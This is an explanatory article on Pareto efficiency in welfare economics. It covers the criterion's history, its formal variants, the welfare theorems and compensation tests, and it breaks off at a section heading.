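# Pareto efficiency in welfare economics: origins, formal variants and known limits

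## What Pareto's criterion says and where it came from

Pareto efficiency is a standard economists use to judge outcomes for a group of people. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The standard is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer who became an economist and later a sociologist. It belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares how well different arrangements serve people, and to social choice theory, the study of how to derive a group's ranking of options from its members' rankings.

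Pareto's criterion addresses the difficulty of weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, one better for Ann and the other better for Ben. A follower of Jeremy Bentham would estimate how much satisfaction each person gets from each policy, add up the amounts and pick the larger total. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whether Ann's gain is larger or smaller than Ben's loss. Blaug (2007) observes in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* that economists before Pareto had no compelling way to make such comparisons. They mostly fell back on Bentham's convention of counting everybody equally.

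The difficulty gets worse if utility, the economist's number for a person's satisfaction, records only a ranking. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences just as well as 300, 2 and 1, but any sum of her numbers and Ben's depends on which set is used. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, took this view of utility in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he held that even if someone could measure the strength of preferences, nobody could say how strongly Ann must prefer an option to make up for Ben's opposite preference. Pareto's criterion avoids the problem by ranking two outcomes only when people's interests do not conflict.

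### From a sum to a criterion, 1894–1909

Pareto did not start out with that restriction. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces Pareto's interest to his politics. He favoured free trade and wanted to show mathematically that a competitive economy serves its members better than one in which the state plays a large part. Léon Walras, his predecessor at Lausanne, had made a similar argument, but Pareto thought it circular as a defence of private property because Walras had assumed private property at the outset.

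Pareto's first attempt, *The Maximum of Utility Given by Free Competition*, appeared in July 1894. It concerned production coefficients, the amounts of each input that go into a unit of each good. Pareto showed that the coefficients competition brings about by minimising costs are the same ones that maximise society's satisfaction net of the sacrifices of production. To get a single figure for society, he converted everyone's consumption into one reference good at market prices. If a kilo of meat exchanges for two kilos of wheat, a person who consumes a kilo of each enjoys the satisfaction of three kilos of wheat. He added these satisfactions across people.

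Two fellow economists, Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone, objected that the satisfactions of different people are different in kind and do not add up. Pareto answered with a revised proof. Let a production coefficient change slightly, and write λᵢ for the gain or loss this brings to person *i*, measured in units of the reference good. Write φᵢ for the satisfaction that person *i* gets from one more unit of that good. The change in the person's satisfaction is then λᵢφᵢ. Nobody can compare the φᵢ of different people, but all of them are positive, so the sign of λᵢ is enough to show whether person *i* gains or loses. If every λᵢ is positive, everyone gains and the change should go further. If some are positive and others negative, Pareto summed the λᵢ, which are quantities of a single good, and placed society's maximum where the sum reaches zero. (He remarked that while the sum is positive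 the gainers could compensate the losers, an idea that later economists turned into a test of its own.)

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell showed in 1897 how much depends on whether one sums satisfactions or goods. A small rise in a price above its competitive level hurts buyers and helps sellers. If one adds up their satisfactions, the total generally changes, so some price other than the competitive one can produce a larger total. Competition maximises total satisfaction only in special cases, such as when all traders own the same quantities of goods. Wicksell's calculation assumes that satisfactions can be added, which Pantaleoni and Barone had denied. Mornati finds no sign that Pareto knew of the calculation.

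In his *Cours d'économie politique* (1896–97), Pareto gave a clearer version of the revised proof and separated two meanings of "utility". He called a thing's capacity to satisfy a person's need or desire *ophelimity*, and kept "utility" for its capacity to do the person objective good. A bitter medicine that a sick child refuses has utility but no ophelimity for the child. His economic criterion uses ophelimity, so each person judges their own satisfaction.

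In December 1898 Pareto told Pantaleoni that he had found a way around the impossibility of measuring ophelimity, a method he had written up for a student association in Lausanne. As Mornati (2020) reconstructs it in *Vilfredo Pareto*, the method starts by asking a person which combinations of two goods are equally good and drawing a line through them, called an indifference curve. Each curve then gets an index number, which is arbitrary except that a preferred curve must get a higher one. Francis Edgeworth had worked from degrees of utility to the curves, but Pareto began with the curves, which he took to come directly from experience, so he could leave out degrees of utility.

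The criterion itself took its final form in a quarrel. In 1902 the mathematician Gaetano Scorza wrote that economists were still very far from a mathematical proof of laissez-faire. Pareto's reply contained, for the first time, an explicit condition for what he called the maximum of ophelimity for a society:

dΦ₁/φ₁ + dΦ₂/φ₂ + … = 0

Here dΦᵢ is the change in person *i*'s total ophelimity after a small move away from the position, and φᵢ is again the positive satisfaction from one more unit of the reference good. Since every φᵢ is positive, the terms can sum to zero only if the move raises some people's ophelimity and lowers that of others, or leaves everyone's unchanged.

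The *Manual of Political Economy* (1906, with a revised French edition in 1909) says that the members of a community enjoy maximum ophelimity in a position when no small step away from it would increase everyone's ophelimity or reduce everyone's. Pareto added that any such step must please some members and displease others.

This definition differs from modern usage in two ways. First, it covers only small steps, so a position could pass even if some distant alternative would be better for everyone. Modern definitions compare an outcome with every feasible alternative. Second, its wording excludes only steps by which *everyone* gains, which is close to what economists now call weak efficiency. Pareto's algebra is stricter. In discussing monopoly, he supposed that a firm's surplus went to some members of society while the rest stayed as they were. The sum above is then positive, so the original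 position was not a maximum, even though the change did not benefit everyone.

The result did not support Pareto's politics. He argued in 1902 that free competition leads to a maximum of this kind, but so would a tyrant who forced traders to the same result. In the *Manual* he found a case where competition does worse. To reach the maximum, a business with high fixed costs, such as a railway, would have to charge its customers a flat sum for those costs and then sell each unit at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more. Pareto thought private firms could hardly do this, while a collectivist state could collect the flat sum as a tax. But state officials might cost more than entrepreneurs and work less efficiently. He concluded that the choice between free competition and collectivism has to rest on considerations outside pure economics.

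### Comparing people after Pareto

Pareto allowed comparisons between people in his sociology. Milanovic (2015), in *Pareto on Pareto optimum*, discusses his example of a thief. Sending the thief to prison makes honest people better off and the thief worse off, so an economist cannot recommend it as an economist. Politicians do it anyway because they judge that society's gain exceeds the thief's loss. In a 1913 paper, Pareto sketched the arithmetic, with a government weighting its citizens' interests in view of some goal, such as the prosperity of the community. The weights are political, and he did not claim that they could be derived from observation.

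For more than a generation, economists disagreed about whether welfare could be compared between people. Arthur Pigou, the leading welfare economist at Cambridge, held that moving purchasing power from richer to poorer people must increase welfare except in very special circumstances, a claim that requires such comparisons on a large scale. In 1935, Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics sided with Pareto and went further, calling these comparisons empirically meaningless. Blaug cites Peter Hennipman's distinction between comparing others' well-being through empathy, as a matter of fact, and comparing it as an ethical judgement. Robbins's objection is serious for comparisons that claim to report facts, but it doesn't apply to those an economist openly offers as ethical judgements, which is much how Pareto had treated the thief.

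Robbins's attack on interpersonal comparisons made a criterion that doesn't need them more attractive, though the label "Pareto optimality" became popular only later. Blaug credits Ian Little with popularizing it. Little wrote on welfare economics in the 1950s and insisted that a judgement about distribution must accompany any finding of Pareto optimality. "Efficiency" means the same thing here and is less misleading than "optimality", which suggests one best outcome.

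### Improvement, strong efficiency and weak efficiency

Each of *n* people ranks a set of feasible outcomes, and the number uᵢ(x) represents how person *i* ranks outcome *x*. A higher number means only that the person prefers that outcome.

- Outcome *y* is a **Pareto improvement** on *x* if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person *i*, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one.
- A feasible outcome *x* is **strongly Pareto efficient**, or simply Pareto efficient, if no feasible *y* is a Pareto improvement on it.
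- A feasible outcome *x* is **weakly Pareto efficient** if there is no feasible *y* with uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every person *i*.

Every strongly efficient outcome is also weakly efficient, because a change that benefits everybody is one kind of Pareto improvement. But a weakly efficient outcome may not be strongly efficient, as a case with two people and four feasible outcomes shows.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Status |
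|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | weakly efficient only |
| B | 7 | 5 | strongly efficient |
| C | 4 | 8 | strongly efficient |
| D | 3 | 3 | neither |

Moving from A to B helps Ann and leaves Ben at 5, so A is not strongly efficient. It is still weakly efficient, because no alternative helps both people. B doesn't help Ben, and C and D lower Ann's number. D is neither strongly nor weakly efficient, since A is better for both people. B and C are efficient in both senses, because every alternative to B puts Ann below 7 and every alternative to C puts Ben below 8.

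The criterion cannot rank B against C because Ann prefers B and Ben prefers C. A Benthamite who added the numbers would find a tie at 12, but the tie depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If Ben's number for C were 9 instead of 8, his ranking would be the same and so would every verdict in the table, but C would have the higher total.

The criterion also cannot rank A against C, although C is efficient and A is not, because going from A to C would make Ann worse off. An efficient outcome is therefore not always an improvement on an inefficient one. The criterion ranks only four of the six possible pairs, which makes it a partial ordering. The share of pairs it leaves unranked grows quickly with the number of people. If each of ten people chose between two outcomes by tossing a coin, all ten would agree in only one case out of 512.

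In many economic models, every weakly efficient outcome is also strongly efficient, so the difference between the two disappears. This holds when goods are divisible, everyone always wants more, people care only about their own goods, and satisfaction changes smoothly with the amounts. If an outcome is not strongly efficient, some change would help Ann and hurt nobody. After that change, Ann could give a little of some good to each of the others and still be better off than she was originally. Everyone would then be strictly better off, so the original outcome was not weakly efficient either.

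The argument fails when someone already has everything they want. Suppose Ann owns a field and a boat but has no use for the boat, while Ben would like either. Giving Ben the boat is a Pareto improvement. But no division makes both of them strictly better off, because Ann already has everything she wants. The original ownership is therefore weakly efficient but not strongly efficient.

### The weak and strong Pareto principles

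Pareto efficiency is a property of an outcome, relative to the alternatives available. A Pareto principle is a condition on a social ranking, the ordering of outcomes that a rule produces from everyone's preferences. The weak Pareto principle requires the rule to place *x* above *y* whenever every person strictly prefers *x* to *y*. The strong principle requires the same ranking whenever at least one person strictly prefers *x* and nobody prefers *y*.

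Any rule that satisfies the strong principle also satisfies the weak one, since unanimous strict preference is a special case of someone preferring *x* and nobody preferring *y*. But a rule that copies Ben's ranking, ties included, satisfies only the weak principle. When everyone strictly prefers *x*, Ben does too, so the rule ranks *x* higher. In the table above, however, Ben is indifferent between A and B, so the rule ranks them as tied, while the strong principle requires B to rank higher because Ann prefers it.

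The strong principle looks hard to object to, since it favors any change that makes Ann better off and Ben no worse off. Theorists nonetheless tend to use the weak principle to prove impossibilities, because a proof is more powerful the less it assumes. Arrow's theorem is the standard example. It shows that, with at least three alternatives, no rule can satisfy the weak Pareto principle along with four other conditions: the rule must handle every combination of individual rankings, always produce an ordering, rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, and give no single person the power to dictate. Any rule that satisfies the strong principle also satisfies the weak one, so the theorem covers both, and an opponent can't avoid it by accepting only the weak principle.

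### When almost everyone agrees

Unanimity is rare, so one alternative is to rank one outcome above another when some people prefer it and the rest don't object. If the same people exist in both outcomes and each can compare them, this is the strong Pareto principle. The philosopher Larry Temkin showed in 1987 that this rule fails when the outcomes contain different people. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) presents Temkin's example, which involves three possible people. A dash means that the person never exists.

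| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | – |
| v | 1 | – | 2 |
| w | – | 2 | 1 |

Person 1, the only person who exists in both *u* and *v*, prefers *u*. Nobody prefers *v*, so *u* beats *v*. By the same reasoning, *v* beats *w* because person 3 prefers *v*, and *w* beats *u* because person 2 prefers *w*. The ranking is circular, so no outcome is best.

One might reply that each of these steps rests on the preference of a single person, which is hardly near-unanimity. Sakamoto therefore asks for much more support. Out of *n* possible people, *n* − 1 must strictly prefer an outcome, and the remaining one must not prefer the alternative. The cycle comes back anyway. For three people, Sakamoto's construction takes six outcomes:

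| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each outcome beats the one below it because two people prefer it and a third person exists in only one of the two outcomes. Outcome 6 then beats outcome 1 in the same way, since persons 2 and 3 both prefer it.

Person 1's number rises from 1 to 5 as we move up the table from worse outcomes to supposedly better ones. The next "improvement" leads from outcome 1 back around to outcome 6, where person 1 does not exist, and the one after that brings person 1 back with a number of 1. The fall from 5 to 1 never counts as a loss because it happens in two steps, and person 1 cannot compare the outcomes in either step. This cannot happen with a fixed group of people who can all rank every outcome, because a chain of improvements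 in which nobody loses and somebody gains cannot lead back to its starting point.

So the problem comes from people who have no view, and indifference does not cause it. Sakamoto shows that existing people can also lack a view. He imagines three gifted people, each choosing between two careers, such as scholar and artist. Each can rank degrees of success within a career but cannot rank one career against the other. A similar sequence of six outcomes then produces a cycle, even though the population never changes.

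Sakamoto finds a problem with each solution. One can fix the level of well-being at which a life becomes worth living and treat non-existence as equal to it, but this amounts to comparing different people's well-being after all. If the level is very low, this approach also ranks a vast population living barely above that level ahead of a smaller, happy one. One can instead apply the Pareto principle only when the same people exist in both outcomes. This prevents the cycles caused by population changes, but it gives each possible person a kind of veto. A road-safety measure that everyone else prefers would go unranked if it changed whether one particular person survived.

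## Competitive markets and the many efficient outcomes

Pareto argued that free competition leads to an efficient outcome, and later economists turned his argument into an exact theorem about competitive equilibrium. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and makes the best choice they can at those prices, and supply meets demand for every good.

Suppose Ann has 9 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, while Ben has 1 kilo of rice and 9 of beans. Each person's utility is the product of the two amounts they hold, so both start with a utility of 9. If a kilo of rice trades for a kilo of beans, each endowment is worth 10 kilos of either good. People with this kind of utility do best by spending half their budget on each good, so both want 5 kilos of each. Ann trades 4 kilos of rice for 4 kilos of Ben's beans, and both utilities rise to 25.

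### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if each consumer cares only about their own goods and has locally non-satiated preferences. Local non-satiation means that, arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods, there is another bundle the person likes better. Anyone who would always like a little more of something meets this condition.

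The proof is by contradiction. Let p be the prices, eᵢ person *i*'s endowment, xᵢ the bundle that person chooses in equilibrium, and p·xᵢ the cost of that bundle. Suppose that some feasible allocation giving each person *i* a bundle yᵢ is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium.

1. At least one person strictly prefers yᵢ to xᵢ. That person would have bought yᵢ if they could afford it, so p·yᵢ > p·eᵢ.
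2. Everyone else finds yᵢ at least as good as xᵢ, and for them p·yᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ. If yᵢ cost less than they could spend, local non-satiation would guarantee a bundle close to yᵢ that was better still and also affordable. They would have chosen that bundle over xᵢ.
3. Adding up over everyone gives Σ p·yᵢ > Σ p·eᵢ. The new bundles together cost more than all the goods in the economy.
4. A feasible allocation cannot use more of any good than there is. Since prices are never negative, Σ p·yᵢ ≤ Σ p·eᵢ, which contradicts step 3.

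Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, gives a version of the proof with firms. Consumers own the firms, so they can spend the profits as well as the value of their endowments. But each firm has already chosen its most profitable plan at the going prices, so no other plan would add more value at those prices. The Pareto-better bundles would therefore still cost more than everything the economy could supply.

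Only step 2 uses local non-satiation. The lecture notes *First Welfare Theorem* (2018) give an example in which an equilibrium is inefficient without it. There are two goods, with 2 units of each. One consumer's utility is 7 whatever she holds, and the other's is the product of the amounts he holds of the two goods. At equal prices, there is an equilibrium in which each consumer holds (1, 1), since she is indifferent among all bundles. But giving him everything would raise his utility from 1 to 4 without lowering hers.

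The theorem also does not show that an equilibrium exists or that an economy would reach one. Quint describes two people who each own one unit of each of two goods. One cares only about the smaller of her two amounts, so at any positive prices she keeps what she has. The other cares only about the larger of his, so he always wants to swap all of one good for the other. If either good were free, he would want an unlimited amount of it. Supply and demand therefore cannot balance at any prices.

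### Many efficient outcomes

If Ann instead starts with (10, 8) and Ben with (0, 2), their utilities are 80 and 0. Rice and beans again trade one for one. Ann's endowment is worth 18 and Ben's is worth 2, so they trade to reach (9, 9) and (1, 1). Ann's utility rises to 81 and Ben's to 1. This outcome is just as efficient as the one in which each holds (5, 5).

Every split in which each person holds equal amounts of rice and beans is efficient. The square root of a product of two amounts is never larger than their average, and it equals the average only when the amounts are equal. The square roots of Ann's and Ben's utilities therefore add up to 10 when each person holds equal amounts of the two goods, and to less than 10 otherwise. A Pareto improvement on an equal-amounts split would raise the total above 10, so none exists. Any other split is inefficient because its total is below 10, so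 some equal-amounts split gives Ann the same utility and Ben more.

If two people divide 100 units of a single good that they both want more of, a split is efficient if and only if it uses up all 100 units. The splits 50–50, 99–1 and 100–0 are therefore all efficient.

Efficiency thus rules out some allocations but does not rank those that remain, however unequally they divide the goods. In the rice-and-beans economy, which efficient outcome the market reaches depends entirely on the endowments. Ann gets nine-tenths of everything in the second case because she started with nine-tenths of the wealth.

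The theorem is still informative because most possible states of an economy are inefficient, as Allan Feldman points out in *Welfare Economics* (1987), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics. If people made economic decisions by throwing darts, he writes, their chance of hitting an efficient state would be zero. In Ann and Ben's economy, each way of dividing the goods is a point in a square, with Ann's rice measured along one side and her beans along the other. The efficient points form the diagonal, which has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero chance of hitting it. Ann and Ben reach the diagonal by trading at market prices, without anyone planning the result.

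Feldman adds that nobody would want society to settle for an inefficient state, because some alternative is better for all. But the market outcome may not be that alternative. If Ann holds (6, 4) and Ben holds (4, 6), moving to the efficient outcome where Ann has (9, 9) and Ben has (1, 1) would cut Ben's utility from 24 to 1.

### Weighted sums and the weights behind a market

One way to choose among efficient outcomes is to give each person's utility a weight and maximise the weighted sum. If every weight is positive, the resulting outcome is efficient, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from the known result that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum if the set of attainable utilities is convex. The set is convex if the straight line between any two attainable combinations of utilities stays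 inside it.

Ann and Ben's utilities fail this condition. Giving each person (5, 5) yields a total utility of 25 + 25 = 50, while giving everything to one of them yields 100. Whatever the weights, giving everything to the person with the larger weight yields a higher weighted sum than the equal split. But if we use the logarithm of the product as utility, the set becomes convex and everyone's ranking of bundles stays the same. Equal weights then select (5, 5) for each person, and weights of nine to one in Ann's favour select (9, 9) for Ann and (1, 1) for Ben.

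A further complication is that an inefficient outcome can tie for first place when some weights are zero. In the earlier example of Ann's unused boat, a sum that counts only Ann's utility is the same whether or not Ben gets the boat. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising the weighted sum in rounds. Each round applies new weights to the outcomes that tied in the round before, and the last round must give everyone a positive weight. When the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex, an outcome is efficient exactly when it maximises the weighted sum in every round of some such sequence.

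Given suitably concave utilities, a competitive equilibrium also maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, although nobody chooses the weights. Fahli and Galichon explain in *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) that each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money. Suppose Ann has a budget of 18, Ben has a budget of 2, and both have logarithmic utilities. An extra unit of money then adds nine times as much utility for Ben as for Ann, so the market outcome is the one a planner would choose if Ann's utility counted nine times as much as Ben's. The weights are equal only if an extra unit of money adds the same utility for everyone, as economists assume in models where people can transfer utility to each other through payments.

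Such weights can affect policy advice. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) examines their effect in RICE, a model of the climate and the economy that divides the world into regions. RICE normally uses a version of these market weights, called Negishi weights after the economist Takashi Negishi, which give more weight to people in richer regions. When Lang weighted everyone equally and ruled out transfers between regions, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher. When he also let carbon prices differ between regions, cumulative emissions were 21% lower than under the Negishi weights.

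Equal weights do not always favour a stricter policy. In the uniform-price case, the result comes mainly from Africa, which has the highest marginal climate damages and the fastest population growth in the model. Africa would prefer a carbon price more than twice the Negishi one. Raising the uniform price from the Negishi level would help Africa and hurt regions that prefer a lower price, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two prices.

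### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that people can buy whatever they prefer, which is false when one person's consumption affects another (an externality). In an example from *First Welfare Theorem*, there are 2 units of each of two goods, and Ann's utility is the product of her amounts minus Ben's amount of the first good, which we can think of as firewood whose smoke bothers her. At equal prices, both end up with (1, 1), which gives Ann a utility of 0 and Ben a utility of 1. Moving Ann to (5/4, 2/3) and Ben to (3/4, 4/3) would raise Ann's utility to 1/12 and leave Ben's at 1. Ann can afford her new bundle, which costs 23/12 out of her budget of 2, but she cannot buy the reduction in Ben's firewood that would make her better off.

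Feldman describes two standard remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing the harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Ronald Coase argued that clear legal rights could be enough. If the law settles whether a factory may emit smoke, the factory and its neighbour can bargain to an efficient outcome, provided bargaining costs nothing.

Some externalities do not reduce efficiency. Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, consider two consumers and two goods. If consumer 1 gets 0.7 units' worth of benefit from each unit of one good that consumer 2 consumes, consumer 1 would lose only 0.3 units' worth by giving consumer 2 a unit of that good. Market prices don't reflect this benefit, so consumer 1 keeps too much of the good, and no equilibrium in which both people consume both goods is efficient. But if the benefit runs equally in both directions,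 both consumers misjudge the trade-off by the same factor, and the equilibrium is efficient.

**Market power.** Suppose that in the first rice-and-beans example Ann sets the price and Ben can only decide how much to buy. If she asks for 2 kilos of beans per kilo of rice, he buys 1.75 kilos of rice. Ann ends up with (7.25, 4.5) and a utility of about 32.6, compared with 25 at the competitive price. Ben ends up with (2.75, 5.5) and about 15.1. This is inefficient because (6, 6) for Ann and (4, 4) for Ben would give them 36 and 16. Ann cannot reach that allocation by cutting her price, since the lower price would apply to every kilo she sells.

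Normally, when one person's purchases push up a price, sellers gain what buyers lose and the effects cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that these effects generally don't cancel out when people lack information or cannot insure against some risks. Taxes or subsidies could then make everyone better off.

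One of their examples is a tax on alcohol. Drivers with partial insurance do not bear the full cost of accidents, so they take too little care. A small tax is worthwhile if it reduces accidents, because the drinks people give up first are worth barely more to them than they cost. A higher tax makes people give up drinks they value more, so the tax should rise only until this added loss equals the savings from preventing more accidents.

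Greenwald and Stiglitz think that practically all economies have these imperfections, so the result would apply widely. But it concerns what a government could achieve in principle. They leave politics aside, and their test lets the government compensate each household with lump-sum transfers, which is very hard in practice.

**Endless generations.** The theorem can fail even with perfect competition if there is no last generation. Dognini (2026), in *Depth Projections and the Local Nature of the Cass Criterion*, traces this finding to Paul Samuelson's work in 1958. Suppose everyone lives for two periods and owns 9 units of food when young and 1 when old. Food does not keep, and utility is again the product of the amounts eaten in the two periods. If the price of food rises ninefold each period, everyone chooses to consume their own endowment, for a utility of 9. This is a competitive equilibrium.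 But if each young person gave 4 units to an old person, everyone would consume 5 units in each period and have a utility of 25. The people who are old at the start would gain 4 units without having given any. The transfers leave no one worse off only because there is no final generation, which would give food and get none back.

The proof fails at step 3 because the total value of all present and future food is infinite, and comparing two infinite totals is inconclusive. Economists test such cases with the Cass criterion. In its basic form, and under certain conditions on preferences and growth, they add up 1 divided by the price in each period, and the equilibrium is efficient if this sum is infinite. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + … = 9/8, so the equilibrium fails the test. Dognini extends the criterion to economies with production and to populations and endowments that grow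 without limit.

### Adam Smith and the first theorem

Economists often present the first theorem as a formal version of Adam Smith's "invisible hand". In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that a person who seeks only his own gain may be led by an invisible hand to promote an end he did not intend. Feldman traces the theorem's philosophy to this passage but grants that Smith never stated or proved a rigorous version. He credits Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow with doing so between 1934 and 1951.

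Blaug calls the idea that Adam Smith stated a primitive version of the first welfare theorem "a historical travesty". The proof requires buyers and sellers who take prices as given, a notion that Blaug dates to Augustin Cournot in 1838. Smith used "competition" to mean rivalry, in which sellers try to undercut and outdo each other. Blaug also argues that Smith admired commercial society for its growth and had no modern concept of efficiency. The phrase "invisible hand" occurs only once in *The Wealth of Nations*, where Smith discusses why merchants prefer to invest at home.

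Blaug concedes that Smith came close to claiming that free competition maximises the value of a country's output. But that is a different claim from Pareto efficiency, and Feldman himself notes that modern economists replaced Smith's "annual revenue" with Pareto's criterion. The theorem shares with Smith the general idea that self-interested people can benefit others without meaning to, but its account of competition and its standard of success both came later.

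### The second welfare theorem

The second welfare theorem deals with distribution, which the first leaves open. Under stronger assumptions, almost any efficient allocation can become a competitive equilibrium if the government first makes suitable lump-sum transfers, meaning taxes and payments whose size people cannot change by acting differently. Suppose Ann starts with (10, 8) and Ben with (0, 2), and the government wants each to end up with (5, 5). It can move 8 kilos of beans from Ann to Ben, leaving them with (10, 0) and (0, 10). Ann and Ben then reach (5, 5) each by trading at equal prices.

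The main extra assumption is convexity. If a person likes two bundles equally, they must like any mixture of them at least as much, and firms must not have economies of scale. Suppose instead that Ben cares only about the larger of his two amounts. Giving him (5, 0) and Ann (5, 10) is efficient, since he needs 5 kilos of one good to stay as well off and Ann already has everything else. Ann is content with her bundle only if rice costs twice as much as beans. At that price, Ben would sell his 5 kilos of rice for 10 kilos of beans, so there are no prices at which both would keep their bundles.

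Some economists draw a strong policy conclusion from the theorem. Ross Starr, in a textbook quoted by Blaug, writes that governments can redistribute income and leave the provision of housing, education and medical care to the market. The usual objection is that lump-sum transfers are impractical. A government would have to base them on characteristics that people cannot change and have no reason to hide, and it rarely knows enough to do so. A tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel would be a lump-sum tax, but it would have no political support and would not make the distribution fairer.

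William Baumol went further in 2002 and called the second theorem a "fairy tale". He argued that true lump-sum transfers are impossible, because governments use them to correct the results of economic activity. Once people expect this, they have a reason to change how much they work or save, so the transfer is no longer lump-sum. Blaug agrees and adds that the problem is worse in a growing economy, where current behaviour affects future wealth. The theorem still shows that, under its assumptions, market trading does not itself rule out an equal outcome, but it gives governments no practical way to reach one.

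Lang notes that the efficient level of emission cuts depends on who holds the wealth, because people's willingness to pay for cuts generally varies with their income. A government therefore cannot set the efficient level first and decide on the distribution of wealth afterwards.

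## Judging changes that have losers: the status quo and the compensation test

Governments usually start from an existing situation, the status quo, and decide whether to change it, rather than pick from a list of final outcomes. The status quo determines which changes are Pareto improvements. It doesn't affect which outcomes are Pareto efficient, because that depends only on what is feasible.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units of a single good, so that, as before, every split that wastes nothing is efficient. If they start at (40, 40), 20 units are wasted, and moving to (50, 50) is a Pareto improvement because each of them gains 10. If they start at (70, 10), 20 units are also wasted, but Ann would lose 20 by moving to (50, 50). That move is not a Pareto improvement, even though it replaces an inefficient outcome with an efficient one. Starting from (70, 10), the efficient outcomes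 that are Pareto improvements range from (70, 30) to (90, 10). Starting from (40, 40), they range from (40, 60) to (60, 40), so the two ranges have no outcome in common.

### A veto for every loser

If a society makes only Pareto improvements, anyone who expects to lose from a proposal can block it. In the example, Ann can block an even split when the starting point is (70, 10) but not when it is (40, 40).

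The case for such a rule rests on consent. Nobody has to bear a loss for other people's benefit unless they agree to it, so a majority cannot sacrifice a minority, however much it would gain. A railway company that wants to run a line through someone's house has to offer a price the owner will accept. The owner's agreement is also better evidence that the price covers the loss than an official's estimate.

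The case against the rule is that it protects the status quo, however that came about. A slaveholder loses from abolition, so abolition would need his agreement, and he could demand payment for it. Ann can veto any change that takes some of her 70 units, even one that would raise Ben above his 10. The rule can also block changes that could benefit everyone. If a canal needs the consent of a thousand landowners, each has a reason to exaggerate their loss and hold out for a larger payment, and the project may collapse.

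The law sometimes gives losers a right to compensation but no power to block the change. Under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, the government can take property for public use but must compensate the owner. Lozada (2021), an economist critical of cost-benefit analysis, points out that workers who lose their jobs because of government action have no similar right. He attributes the difference to political power, which in the eighteenth century belonged mostly to owners of land and buildings.

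### The compensation test

Nearly every large reform harms someone, so an economist who could recommend only Pareto improvements would have little to say about policy. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a compensation test for judging changes that have losers without the interpersonal comparisons that Robbins had rejected. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. Economists also call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, because it would become an actual one if the gainers paid.

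Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. According to Allan Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that the rest of the community would still gain after fully compensating the landlords. He considered whether to pay them a political question, on which an economist had no special authority. Hicks did not insist on payment either, but he urged economists to state more clearly what compensation would be appropriate, for example through changes in taxes.

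Pareto had mentioned such compensation in 1894, but only while working out where society's maximum lies. Kaldor and Hicks used the possibility of compensation to judge reforms, even when nobody would actually pay it.

### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Adam values an apple at 2 and a loaf at 1, while Eve values an apple at 1 and a loaf at 2. State *x* has more apples and state *y* has more loaves.

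| Goods available | Division | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: 12 apples, 6 loaves | actual: Adam has 2 apples, Eve the rest | 4 | 22 |
| *x*: 12 apples, 6 loaves | possible: Eve has 3 loaves, Adam the rest | 27 | 6 |
| *y*: 6 apples, 12 loaves | actual: Eve has 2 loaves, Adam the rest | 22 | 4 |
| *y*: 6 apples, 12 loaves | possible: Adam has 3 apples, Eve the rest | 6 | 27 |

Moving from *x* to *y* passes the test. Adam gains, and he could give Eve enough of *y*'s goods to reach (6, 27), which both of them prefer to (4, 22). But once they are at *y*, moving back to *x* also passes, so a government that followed the test would go back and forth forever. Eve gains from the move back, and she could give Adam enough of *x*'s goods to reach (27, 6), which both prefer to (22, 4).

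Scitovsky's remedy was to run the test in both directions. The new state counts as better only if redistributing its goods could make everyone better off than in the old state, and redistributing the old state's goods could not make everyone better off than in the new one. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, credit the first condition to Kaldor and the second to a 1940 paper by Hicks.

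The two-way test avoids the contradiction in the example by giving no verdict between *x* and *y*. But its verdict can depend on how the goods are divided. There was no verdict when *y*'s goods were divided so that Adam had 22 and Eve had 4. Suppose instead that the change from *x* brings the same goods but Eve gets all of them, for utilities of (0, 30). The change passes the first half of the test because *y*'s goods could still give (6, 27), and the second half because no division of *x*'s goods gives Eve more than 24. It therefore passes the whole test, although it leaves Adam with nothing.

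### Comparing whole frontiers

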